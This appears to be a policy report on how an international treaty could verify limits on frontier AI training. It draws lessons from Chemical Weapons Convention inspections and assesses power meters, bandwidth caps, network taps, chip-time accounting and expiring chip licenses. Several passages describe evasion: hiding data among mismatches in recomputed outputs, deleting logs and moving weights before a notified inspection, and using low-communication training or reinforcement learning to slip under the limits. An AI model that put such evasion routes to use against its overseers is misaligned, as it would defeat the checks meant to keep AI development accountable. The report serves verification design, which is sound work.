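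Small error rates add up when inspectors measure continuously. A week has 2,016 five-minute periods, so a 1 percent error rate per period would produce about 20 false alarms per site, or 20,000 across 1,000 sites. Measuring for longer before raising an alarm greatly reduces that number. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the monitor that measured for a whole day had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, which would mean about seven false alarms a week across 1,000 sites.

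Suppose inspectors test 1,000 sites once a week, and one of them is being converted. The test detects 90 percent of conversions and wrongly flags 1 percent of sites that are not being converted.

true alarms = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 per week

false alarms = 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 per week

chance that an alarm is true = 0.9 / (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8 percent

The test is good, but the sites that aren't converting outnumber the one that is by 999 to 1. Real conversions would probably be rarer than one site in 1,000. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that even one of the 1,000 sites is converting, the chance that an alarm is correct falls below 1 percent.

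A second indicator can quickly raise the probability that a site is converting. Before the first test, the odds for a particular site are 1 to 999. Each independent indicator multiplies those odds by its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate. For the first test, that ratio is 0.90/0.01, or 90. The rates for the other two indicators in the table are illustrative.

| Evidence about one site | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the site is converting |
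|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power alarm | 90% | 1% | 90 | 8% |
| Also an unexplained order for network equipment | 60% | 5% | 12 | 52% |
| Also a report from an insider | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% |

Inspectors shouldn't wait for all three signs, because only 16 percent of conversions would produce all of them (0.90 × 0.60 × 0.30). An 8 percent chance of conversion is enough to justify a question or a visit, though far too low to justify sanctions. With about 11 alarms a week, inspectors could probably follow up every one. If visits detect 95 percent of conversions and wrongly flag 1 percent of innocent sites, a positive result raises the chance of conversion from 8 percent to about 90 percent.

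The calculation depends on the indicators being independent, and many are not. A company launching a product may order switches, move engineers and fill its data center at the same time. Suppose half of the sites with a false power alarm have also ordered network equipment, instead of 5 percent. An order would then multiply the odds by only 1.2 (0.60/0.50), raising the chance of a real conversion from 8 percent to 10 percent. Inspectors would learn more from a different kind of source, such as an employee who knows what the equipment is for.

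Repeating the same test has a similar limit. Alarms in two consecutive weeks would raise the chance to about 89 percent if errors were random, but a licensed training run will set off the monitor every week until it ends. Inspectors should therefore look for an explanation after the first alarm and record it, so that they don't investigate the same innocent project again.

When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then conducting a focused investigation of the site or the people involved. More serious steps include intrusive checks that the agreement would not normally allow, a temporary shutdown of the suspect's clusters, and partial penalties. A shutdown would be costly for an innocent company, so governments would need much stronger evidence than a single alarm.

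### Is the warning early enough?

To stop a rebuild, governments need to pass a simple timing test:

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time to rebuild

All four times count from the state's decision to rebuild. The next table uses the schedules given earlier for an open rebuild, 36 weeks in the central case and 10 in the fast one, to show how much time is left when each kind of sign first appears. Equipment orders could come earlier than assumed in the table.

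| First sign | Stage | Weeks left, central case | Weeks left, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment or an early insider report | Decision | Up to 36 | Up to 10 |
| Cancelled contracts, rationing or equipment deliveries | Start of conversion | 32 | 9 |
| Training traffic and power cycles | Start of experiments | 20 | 7 |
| The same signs at full scale | Start of the final run | 12 | 5 |

Other governments would detect an open rebuild almost immediately. If they need four weeks to decide how to respond, they have 32 weeks left in the central case and six in the fast one. They could close the state's rented cloud accounts within days, but sanctions might take much longer to work. A rival that responds by rebuilding its own frontier AI at the same speed always fails the test because it starts later, but it would finish only four weeks behind, which may be acceptable.

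A covert conversion of registered sites is harder to stop. Suppose it follows the central schedule and nobody notices until experiments begin in week 16. A weekly test with a 90 percent chance of detecting the conversion will probably flag the site within a week. If the investigation takes three weeks and the decision four, governments have 12 weeks left to respond before the model is finished. On the fast schedule, the same steps end in week 11, a week after the model is finished. Governments would then need an earlier sign or a response they had agreed on in advance.

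Baker and colleagues estimate that checking declarations twice as often would roughly double the cost, and they see little value in saving a few hours if political discussions take days. In the example, the investigation and decision take seven weeks, so governments would gain more by shortening those steps than by buying a faster power meter.

If a state uses only hidden chips, inspectors have no meters at its sites and must rely on satellites, purchase records, intelligence and insiders. These sources are slower than meters, but the rebuild also takes longer, more than four years in the central case. Suppose 500 people know about the project and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting it in any year. The chance of at least one report is about 89 percent over the 226 weeks of the central case, but only 24 percent over the 28 weeks of the fastest covert case. The one-in-1,000 figure is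 invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, though fear or loyalty may affect everyone in a project at once.

### More intrusive monitoring is harder to accept

Inspectors can learn things from a company's training code that they can't learn from a power meter, but the code also contains valuable secrets. Wasil and colleagues expect that governments' willingness to accept intrusive checks will depend partly on how much they distrust one another. The rivals that most need strong verification also have the most reason to fear that inspectors will steal their technology, so they may refuse to sign an agreement. This problem is worse today because monitoring devices are unfinished, and Scher and Thiergart's main substitute for them is more physical access.

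Baker and colleagues consider the locations of chips less sensitive to share than records of their use, which contain model weights and algorithms. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their chip readings protect privacy because they include no weights or training data.

Physical sensors can still expose sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. A meter that takes two readings a second on a site's main supply cable presumably reveals much less than a fast probe on every chip. A government might therefore accept the meter and refuse the probe, even though the probe has better experimental support.

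Baker and colleagues would limit the exposure with secure computers that run agreed tests on a company's data and release only the result. Governments could also reserve intrusive checks for sites already under suspicion, as with challenge inspections in chemical arms control, or rely more on their own satellites and other equipment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the first few nuclear arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied only on such equipment for verification.

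Scher and colleagues borrow from those treaties. Their draft agreement lets the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, based on their existing intelligence services. It also requires the technical body to give both countries all the information it receives or produces. A French or Japanese company would therefore have to assume that anything inspectors learned about its data centers would reach both governments. That gives the company's own government a reason to resist the more intrusive checks.

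## How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles a convertible industry

Governments have banned one product that a large civilian industry could help make. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, forbids its 193 member states from developing, producing, holding or using chemical weapons, but it does not limit the size of their chemical industries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects declarations about those industries and sends inspectors to check them.

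Eight states declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and have destroyed all of them, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). The United States destroyed the last in July 2023. That leaves mostly an industry that could make more.

### Purpose and quantity

The Convention covers every toxic chemical and every precursor, meaning an ingredient used to make one, except those intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", according to the treaty text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't rely on toxicity; and law enforcement. A ban on particular substances would have been bad for business, because many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses, and easy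 to evade, because chemists keep discovering new ones.

Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water and isn't on any of the treaty's lists, but a cylinder of chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an air force intends to drop it on a town. Quantity matters because intentions are hard to prove. A company that holds a hundred times as much of a poison as it needs for its product can't rely on the exemption unless it has a permitted use for the rest.

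The rule also covers unlisted chemicals. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists once studied as a possible painkiller. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the organization's head replied that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity makes it a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. The nerve agent used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 wasn't on the treaty's lists either. Members added its chemical family in 2019, the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

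### Schedules and thresholds

Inspectors can't examine every container of every toxic chemical, so the treaty sorts plants by risk. Three lists, called schedules, rank chemicals by their danger as weapons and their commercial use. A fourth class covers other plants that make organic chemicals, even if they have never handled a listed chemical.

| Class | Typical contents | Annual amount that requires a declaration | Annual amount that allows routine inspection |
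|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and ricin | Special rules, with a national ceiling of one tonne | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other chemical production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

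The inspection thresholds come from NACWC, and the declaration thresholds for the last class come from Part IX of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

The convention caps stocks only for Schedule 1 chemicals. A member may use these chemicals for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, but its total stock may not exceed one tonne, nor may it acquire more than one tonne in a year. Apart from small exceptions for protective work and research, production must take place in a single small facility, and the FAS text of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limits the size of the vessels there. If all 193 members held the maximum, they would have 193 tonnes, less than 0.3 percent of what the eight possessor states once declared.

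In return for accepting paperwork and inspections, companies can make as much of the other chemicals as they can sell. In 2023, members reported trading about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, nearly eight times the weight of all the chemical weapons ever declared. One of these chemicals, phosgene, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Under the treaty, members must also avoid hampering the peaceful development of chemistry.

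### How often inspectors come

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, the same number as in 2024. The table compares these inspections with the number of declared sites at the end of 2024.

| Class | Declared sites | Open to routine inspection | Inspections in 2025 | Average time between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 49 | 4.7 years |
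| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 130 | 34 years |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

(The last column divides the sites open to inspection by the year's inspections. Actual intervals vary because selection is partly random and partly based on risk.)

If inspectors chose among the other facilities at random, a plant that began cheating would have about a 3 percent chance of being inspected in the first year and a 26 percent chance over ten years. It would also have time to prepare, since the treaty requires at least 120 hours' notice for inspections of these plants and Schedule 3 sites, and 48 hours for Schedule 2 sites. The treaty limits annual inspections of a country's Schedule 3 sites and other facilities combined to three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 declared sites,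 so further growth in its industry does not raise the limit.

The American Chemical Society describes a routine visit as a cooperative event at which inspectors verify the contents of a declaration. They aren't searching for hidden weapons. In 2024, inspectors recommended that 108 of the 200 sites supply more information in their declarations, and found 11 with issues that needed further attention. Three plants shouldn't have been on the inspection list. Inspectors took samples on only six visits.

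Trade records are less reliable. In 2023, the sender's and receiver's reports disagreed for 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals large enough to require a declaration. Most of these discrepancies are probably clerical, but a small illegal shipment would be hard to find among so many.

Inspections fell from 241 in 2019 to about 80 a year during the pandemic. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though it warned in March that travel costs and poor security might keep it from completing the 2026 plan. Even at 241 inspections a year, the average site would be inspected once every 21 years.

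### Former weapons plants

The Convention is much stricter with plants that have made chemical weapons. A member had to declare any such plant used since 1946, stop work there at once, close it within 90 days of joining and destroy it. The definition includes plants that filled weapons as well as those that made the chemicals. It excludes facilities with a capacity below one tonne and commercial plants where a banned substance is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3 percent of output.

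A government could convert a plant to peaceful use only in exceptional cases of compelling need and with the approval of the other members. The converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian plant that doesn't handle Schedule 1 chemicals. Under the rules in OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, the owner must destroy all specialized equipment and remove the building's special features. Inspectors then have access for ten years, after which the OPCW's governing council decides what further checks are needed.

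Fourteen states declared 97 weapons plants. By the end of 2023, they had destroyed 74 and converted 23. Inspectors still return to some of the converted plants, including two in Libya in 2024 and, more recently, one in Russia and one in Iraq.

The Convention left the general chemical industry in place but removed the dedicated weapons plants. This matters for any comparison with AI, because people sometimes describe the Convention as proof that the world can leave a dangerous industry in place. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to dismantle or permanently alter the clusters that trained frontier models, while letting companies keep running finished models elsewhere. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues wouldn't require this while a country remained under it.

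### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections can cover only declared sites, but a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any location in the suspect's territory. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* overview describes the principle as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal.

The procedure runs on a short clock:

1. The requesting state names the site and explains its concern. The OPCW notifies the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
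2. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, for which it needs three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31 votes.
3. The host must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival, and the team can monitor vehicles leaving.
4. The host must provide access to the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival. It can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and negotiate which rooms the team enters, but has to make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way if it refuses access to something.
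5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

The voting rule would be useful in an AI agreement, because stopping an inspection takes 31 votes and the suspected country has at most one. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses a consensus rule, so the United States or China could presumably block action against itself.

No state is publicly known to have used the procedure, and the OPCW received no requests in 2024. Inspectors have practiced it, including in a US trial that the OPCW reported in 2001. The United States has accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba has accused the United States, but neither accuser requested an inspection.

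Governments probably hold back for several reasons. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could face a request from the accused in return. The lack of precedent also makes any request look more hostile. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of launching airstrikes, partly because one of the targets was a questionable choice.

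The OPCW's own staff can't start a challenge inspection. When governments raised allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, the Director-General told the council that the organization had no authority to act on its own initiative and had received no sufficiently substantiated request. An AI agreement that relied on challenge inspections would need members willing to request them or inspectors with the power to start them.

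### What the industry could still do

The treaty's thresholds depend much more on what a plant made last year than on what it could make next month. This is a serious gap for multipurpose plants, which use the same equipment to make a different product every few weeks. A plant that made 150 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals last year might have equipment more useful for making weapons than one that made 5,000 tonnes of a single product. Yet the first plant's owner does not have to declare it if its output stayed below the other thresholds.

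The arms-control scholar Jonathan Tucker argued in 2007 that inspectors should pay more attention to multipurpose plants in the "other facilities" class. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has also drawn attention to small and versatile production equipment, and has recommended treating chemicals made by biological processes the same way as those made by conventional synthesis, since the end product can be the same. Members were still discussing biological processes in 2024.

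By March 2026, a group under the same board had studied AI and submitted its report for approval. Its subjects include automated and remotely operated laboratories and software that predicts the properties of molecules. These tools could reduce the number of skilled people a weapons program needs, though they may also help inspectors.

Members evidently accept this remaining latency, since none has limited the number or capacity of multipurpose plants. They rely on the further steps needed to get from such a plant to a usable weapon, and on the expectation that someone would notice an attack. Syria is the hardest test of how well members can detect a program that a government lies about.

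### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets carrying sarin killed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), more than 1,400 people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. It declared its weapons and gave up its declared chemicals for destruction abroad, and inspectors eventually confirmed that 27 production plants had been destroyed. Judged only by what Syria declared, this was a great success.

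Inspectors found problems with Syria's declaration almost immediately. Since 2014 they have raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding another production plant, four research sites and work on six more chemical agents. Inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research center in Barzah in 2018, and Syria still hadn't explained its presence six years later.

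Inspectors knew that Syria's declaration was false, but not where the weapons were. The team investigating who was responsible for attacks still couldn't enter the country in 2024. Inspectors got wide access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that over 100 locations may have been part of the program, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*, and the new government's documents and cooperation made the discovery possible.

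Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria then destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. Inspectors were still finding probable weapons equipment in early November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Even a cooperative host could lose track of evidence. When a team arrived at a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, officials said the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

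Penalties also came slowly. In July 2020, the OPCW's council responded to three chemical attacks from March 2017 by giving Syria 90 days to declare its full chemical weapons program. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the members suspended some of its rights in the organization. By comparison, the central estimate for openly rebuilding frontier AI was eight months.

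Syria hid military stocks and laboratories during a civil war, so its case is weak evidence about whether inspectors would notice a commercial chemical plant that had switched to making weapons. For AI, it is more relevant to hidden chips and false inventories than to the conversion of a well-known data center. Inspectors may discover within a year that a country's chip records are inconsistent, but be unable to find the chips until the government changes.

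### How far the comparison with AI holds

**The value of what states give up.** Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, about 1 percent of the military dead, and armies with masks and protective clothing can usually keep fighting. Chemical weapons are much more effective against unprotected civilians, as in the Ghouta attack. Most governments that had other powerful weapons lost little by giving up chemical ones. Frontier AI is worth far more to the states that would have to forgo it, because the same model could improve their weapons, economies and scientific research. A training limit would therefore face constant pressure that the Convention has mostly avoided.

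A state that makes a toxic agent still has to fill munitions, store them, and train people to use them. Each step needs people and equipment that inspectors may find, and the Convention bans the munitions as well as the chemicals. A finished AI model needs much less further work, because its owner can run it on the chips that trained it and copy it to another large site in minutes. Monitoring therefore has to detect a violation before the model is finished, while most of the visible work is still under way. Using the model in weapons or intelligence systems could still take a long time.

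One tonne of nerve agent is enough to test masks and antidotes but of little use in a war between large armies, so the Convention can allow defensive research without giving every member an arsenal. It also requires members to help one another with protection, and a fund for Ukraine had received 8.2 million euros by March 2026.

An AI agreement can't easily copy this exception. A government might want a frontier model to test its cyber defenses, but once it had one, it could make as many copies as its chips can run. An exception for defensive research would therefore allow exactly what the agreement is meant to forbid. Existing models can help defend computer networks against somewhat stronger ones, but nobody has shown a defense against the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues fear.

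The quantity test in the general purpose criterion would work better for computing power than for models. Inspectors could check whether the number of chips a site uses is consistent with the customers it claims to serve. An operator that used a million H100-equivalents but reported sales typical of a company with 100,000 would have to explain the difference. However, chips that produce training data or reinforcement learning attempts can appear to be doing ordinary work, so the test would mainly catch crude cheating.

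**Time to a decisive advantage.** Syria's hidden bombs gravely endangered Syrians, but discovering them 12 years late didn't change the balance of power between large states. A small illegal chemical stockpile wouldn't let its owner disarm a nuclear-armed rival, which is probably why the convention's members tolerate inspections decades apart.

For AI, how much delay in detecting a violation is tolerable depends on what the rebuilt model can do. If a state only regains the last frontier model, its rivals could probably tolerate some delay, because they have known that model's abilities for years and may still have a copy of it or something similar. If the state instead trains a model that could quickly produce a much stronger one, a warning a month after training finished might be worthless. The Convention's long record of survivable violations is little reassurance in that case.

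AI's concentration makes it much easier to monitor than the chemical industry. The chemical industry has 5,502 declared sites in 80 countries, while five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. The 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 could fill at most 1,600 sites of 10,000 each, and the real number of large sites is smaller because many are much bigger. With 200 visits a year, inspectors could reach each site at least once every eight years on average, and they could use meters and cameras to monitor sites between visits. This concentration favors tolerating a large AI industry, provided inspectors know where most of the chips are. It also makes enforcement harder, because the two governments with the most capacity would have to accept the closest supervision.

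**Traces and visible use.** A chemical attack leaves victims and contaminated soil. Samples that inspectors took in 2025 from barrels buried in Syria still contained a chemical warfare agent and the substance it breaks down into. Proving who used a weapon takes much longer than learning that it was used. People knew that the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita had been attacked, but the OPCW did not attribute the attack to the former government's air force until January 2026, more than nine years after a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder there.

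A state could keep a model secret for years while using it to plan operations, design weapons or improve its software. Training also leaves less evidence than chemical production does. Under the Convention, up to five days can pass between the notice of a challenge inspection and access to the site. In that time, the operator of a data center could stop the run, move the weights, delete the logs and put the chips back to serving customers. The network wiring would remain, but it might also have an innocent use. Inspections modeled on the Convention's would therefore need either much shorter notice or records that the operator can't alter.

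The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a converted weapons plant to be no easier to turn back than an ordinary civilian plant. This rule would be much weaker if applied to AI, because it works only if ordinary civilian facilities are themselves hard to convert. An AI cluster could meet the standard by becoming as hard to convert as a typical inference site, but such a site might need only a few weeks to begin training if it has good networking.

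## Technical limits that allow inference and hinder training

Governments could make an inference site slower to convert to training by changing the chips or the equipment around them. These limits would make a large training run impractical, but companies would continue to sell AI services and most customers wouldn't notice the limits. An operator that wanted to train would first have to break them, which would take time, leave evidence, or both.

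*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Five include limits on the links between chips, three include rerunning some of the declared work to check it, and three include chip licenses. Anthropic already limits the traffic leaving its systems to keep a thief from quickly copying a model's weights. But as tools for verifying a training limit, all these measures are still designs or small prototypes.

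### Slower links between groups of chips

In ordinary training, groups of chips exchange corrections at every step, while in inference they mostly handle text. Scher and Thiergart calculated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, on groups of 128 H100s, which they call pods:

1. The corrections take up about 810 gigabytes. A step lasts 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second.
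2. A pod that serves customers reads up to 40,000 tokens per second, or about 85 kilobytes.
3. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.
4. Low-communication training narrows the gap. If the pods exchange updates 100 times less often and make each one 100 times smaller, they need about 13 megabytes per second.
5. A limit of 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit) leaves room for inference and makes even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

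The operator applies the limit by keeping the fast links inside each pod and sending all other traffic through a network device with a physical switch. One setting allows 1 megabit per second and the other allows 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors and cameras check the setting, which doesn't require access to the company's code or weights. The operator occasionally needs the fast setting because loading the model at the slow one would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast setting once every 48 hours.

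The right bandwidth limit depends on the service. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the analyst Joshua Clymer uses Google's total traffic to estimate that an average rack, with the power of about 100 H100s, receives only 20 kilobytes per second. But a rack of 72 fast chips working at full speed might need 1.4 megabytes per second, 11 times Scher and Thiergart's limit. The output format also matters. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that AI services often send each token to the customer in a package of about 250 bytes. With this packaging, a group of 256 chips would send 96 megabytes per second, compared with less than one megabyte for the tokens alone. The operator would therefore have to add the packaging outside the limited link.

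A pod can also train a model by itself. At 40 percent utilization, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the upper threshold in the draft agreement, in about seven and a half months, but would need 62 years to reach 10^26. The limit therefore blocks frontier training much better than it blocks small violations, as long as pods are small. Some of Google's TPU pods have more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier run could fit inside one.

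The idea comes from the "fixed set" proposal, published by Kulp and colleagues in 2024. In their version, the manufacturer builds the limit into the chips, so each chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small group of other chips. The owner can't enlarge the group by buying better switches. The limit would apply only to new chips, not to the millions already in use. If the world's stock kept growing about two and a half times a year, chips made under the new rule would make up 60 percent of it after one year. If an agreement halted production instead, the old chips would remain the large majority.

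### The July 2026 prototype

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the network version on real chips, with supervision from a MIRI researcher. They used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a 100-gigabit-per-second link. A program on each server reported that server's network traffic to a central database every 15 seconds, and the database raised an alarm if traffic passed a threshold.

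| Work | Models | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion parameters | About 1 GB/s in one measurement, 2 to 3 GB/s in others |
| Text inference | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Bursts of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | Almost none between exchanges, then bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |

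Ordinary training used about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as text inference, even by the lowest measurement. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second and an alarm if a server sends more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. Image generation came close to both thresholds in a test where the servers made one image every two seconds, so a busier service would probably exceed the limit.

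DiLoCo, which lets each server train alone for many steps, cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alarm still detected it easily because each exchange far exceeded the threshold. Under an enforced limit of 1 megabyte per second, transferring those 100 gigabytes would have taken about 28 hours. The ordinary run probably took less than an hour and a half, judging by its traffic, so the limit would have slowed DiLoCo perhaps 10 to 20 times, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted.

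Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the approach promising and think engineers could install a simple version with a few person-weeks of work. They also describe serious limits to their test:

- It used four chips and small models, and the chips lacked the fast internal links of a real training cluster.
- The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify the reports.
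- Readings every 15 seconds are too coarse to show short bursts, and the program didn't monitor every possible connection.
- Loading a model exceeds the limit, so a real system would need an exception for it.
- They didn't test reinforcement learning, methods that train only a small share of the weights, or the many small experiments that AI companies run.
- Better methods of distributed training might eventually work within the limit.

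Several other prototypes exist. In 2026, Amodo Design, an engineering company that also supplied the chip and sensors for Kimpson's power tests, limited the traffic of individual trays of chips by using network cards with their own processors. Amodo also built a network tap, as a group called Ulyssean had done in 2025. A related 2026 test used Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which recognizes training from a chip's own readings.

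### Taps and recomputed answers

A bandwidth limit restricts how much data passes through a cable, but inspectors learn nothing about its content. A network tap lets them check the content later without giving them a copy:

1. The operator declares which model and software it is running.
2. A tap on the cable calculates a hash of the passing data, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. It sends inspectors the hash and the time.
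3. The operator keeps the original data.
4. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure, isolated computer.
5. That computer runs the declared model on the recorded questions and compares its answers with the recorded ones.

Sampling reduces the checking needed. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handles. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* raises the question of which part of the traffic to hash. Operators rarely keep each packet's address information, so they couldn't reproduce a hash that included it.

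*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a network tap that doesn't require the operator and inspectors to trust each other's equipment. Passive splitters divide the light in a fiber-optic cable, so the operator can see everything the tap sends to inspectors and confirm that it contains only hashes. Nobody has built the complete device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration version in several months.

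In existing data centers, taps are easiest to add where cables leave the building. Stock exchanges already use similar devices to record trades. Cankaya estimates that the parts to tap these cables at a site like Colossus 1 would cost $885,000, even with 100 times the expected traffic, compared with about $9.3 billion for the site. Taps on the fiber links between chips would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data center's cost. The copper links inside racks are harder to tap because only the makers of the switches or signal-boosting chips could add a tap, and they would need at least a year to start production.

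Recomputing a model's answer may not reproduce it exactly, because chips round numbers differently depending on how they group the work. Inspectors must therefore tolerate some mismatches, and a dishonest operator could hide data among them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fully used site with 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits per second in the worst case. The problem may be solvable, since in April 2026 DeepSeek published software that makes a model's results exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. Even with repeatable results, a tap at the edge of the site would miss work whose results never leave the building.

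### Accounting for each chip's time

Even if every sampled answer is genuine, the chips may have done other work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, therefore treats memory checks as an optional addition to taps. Clymer describes how inspectors could account for a site's whole capacity. They first recompute the answers to confirm that the declared model produced them. They then rerun a sample to measure how much chip time or memory such answers require, and scale this up to the site's full traffic. If the chips could provide much more than that total, the difference needs an explanation.

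The check should count chip-hours rather than FLOP. Inference may use only 5 percent of a chip's peak speed while keeping the chip busy, so counting operations would make the other 95 percent look free. Some chips also sit idle at night, when customers send fewer requests, which complicates the check. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that operators switch off any hardware whose work inspectors can't verify.

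A memory check could also make it harder to hide a model on the chips. Inspectors have the chips fill their spare memory with random-looking data that takes time to generate, then ask for small pieces of it without warning. A chip can answer quickly only if it has stored the data, which leaves little room for a hidden model.

Both checks can work with existing chips, but they have to be very accurate. At the example site with 24,576 H100s, a 5 percent error leaves about 1,200 chips unexplained. Across all the chips in the United States at the end of 2025, the same error would leave about 575,000 H100-equivalents unexplained, which is more than the MIRI researcher's high guess for how many chips might escape monitoring altogether.

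### Licenses that expire

A chip license would limit how long a chip can run without official permission. An authority issues a digital license for a particular chip, signed so that others can't forge it. The chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, checks the signature and lets the chip work until the license expires, after which the owner has to apply for another. The chip can check the license without an internet connection, so this is usually called "offline licensing".

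Manufacturers could in principle add licensing to some existing chips through a firmware update, but the licensing would be only as reliable as the chip's protection against altered firmware. A stronger version needs extra hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it, and controls what the chip may do. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

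The length of the license matters a great deal because one million H100-equivalents could finish the reference run in 14.5 days, well within a 30-day license. The experiments and final run together would take about 72 days of chip time in the central case, so a rebuilding state would need to renew the license twice.

Who signs the licenses matters even more. If only an American authority could sign, the system would restrain China but not the United States. Requiring both countries' signatures would restrain both, but it would also let either one shut down the other's commercial AI by refusing to renew, which few governments would accept.

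### Does reinforcement learning get around the limits?

Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, which the limits are meant to allow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their method may not stop reinforcement learning, and Clymer argues that the usual proposals would hardly slow training. This objection is serious if a state only needs reinforcement learning on an existing model, but much weaker if it needs a new pretraining run.

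Clymer thought at first that governments would have to meet at least one of three strict standards.

| Measure | Standard | His view of what one year of preparation allows |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for computation or memory | Declared inference explains more than 95 percent | Probably practical, but nobody had demonstrated a robust version |
| Erasing the chips' memory | Every few minutes | Perhaps impractical, since it must cover more than 99.99 percent of the memory |
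| Recomputing outputs | Less than 0.01 percent of output could hide other data | Probably practical, but perhaps not even to 1 percent |

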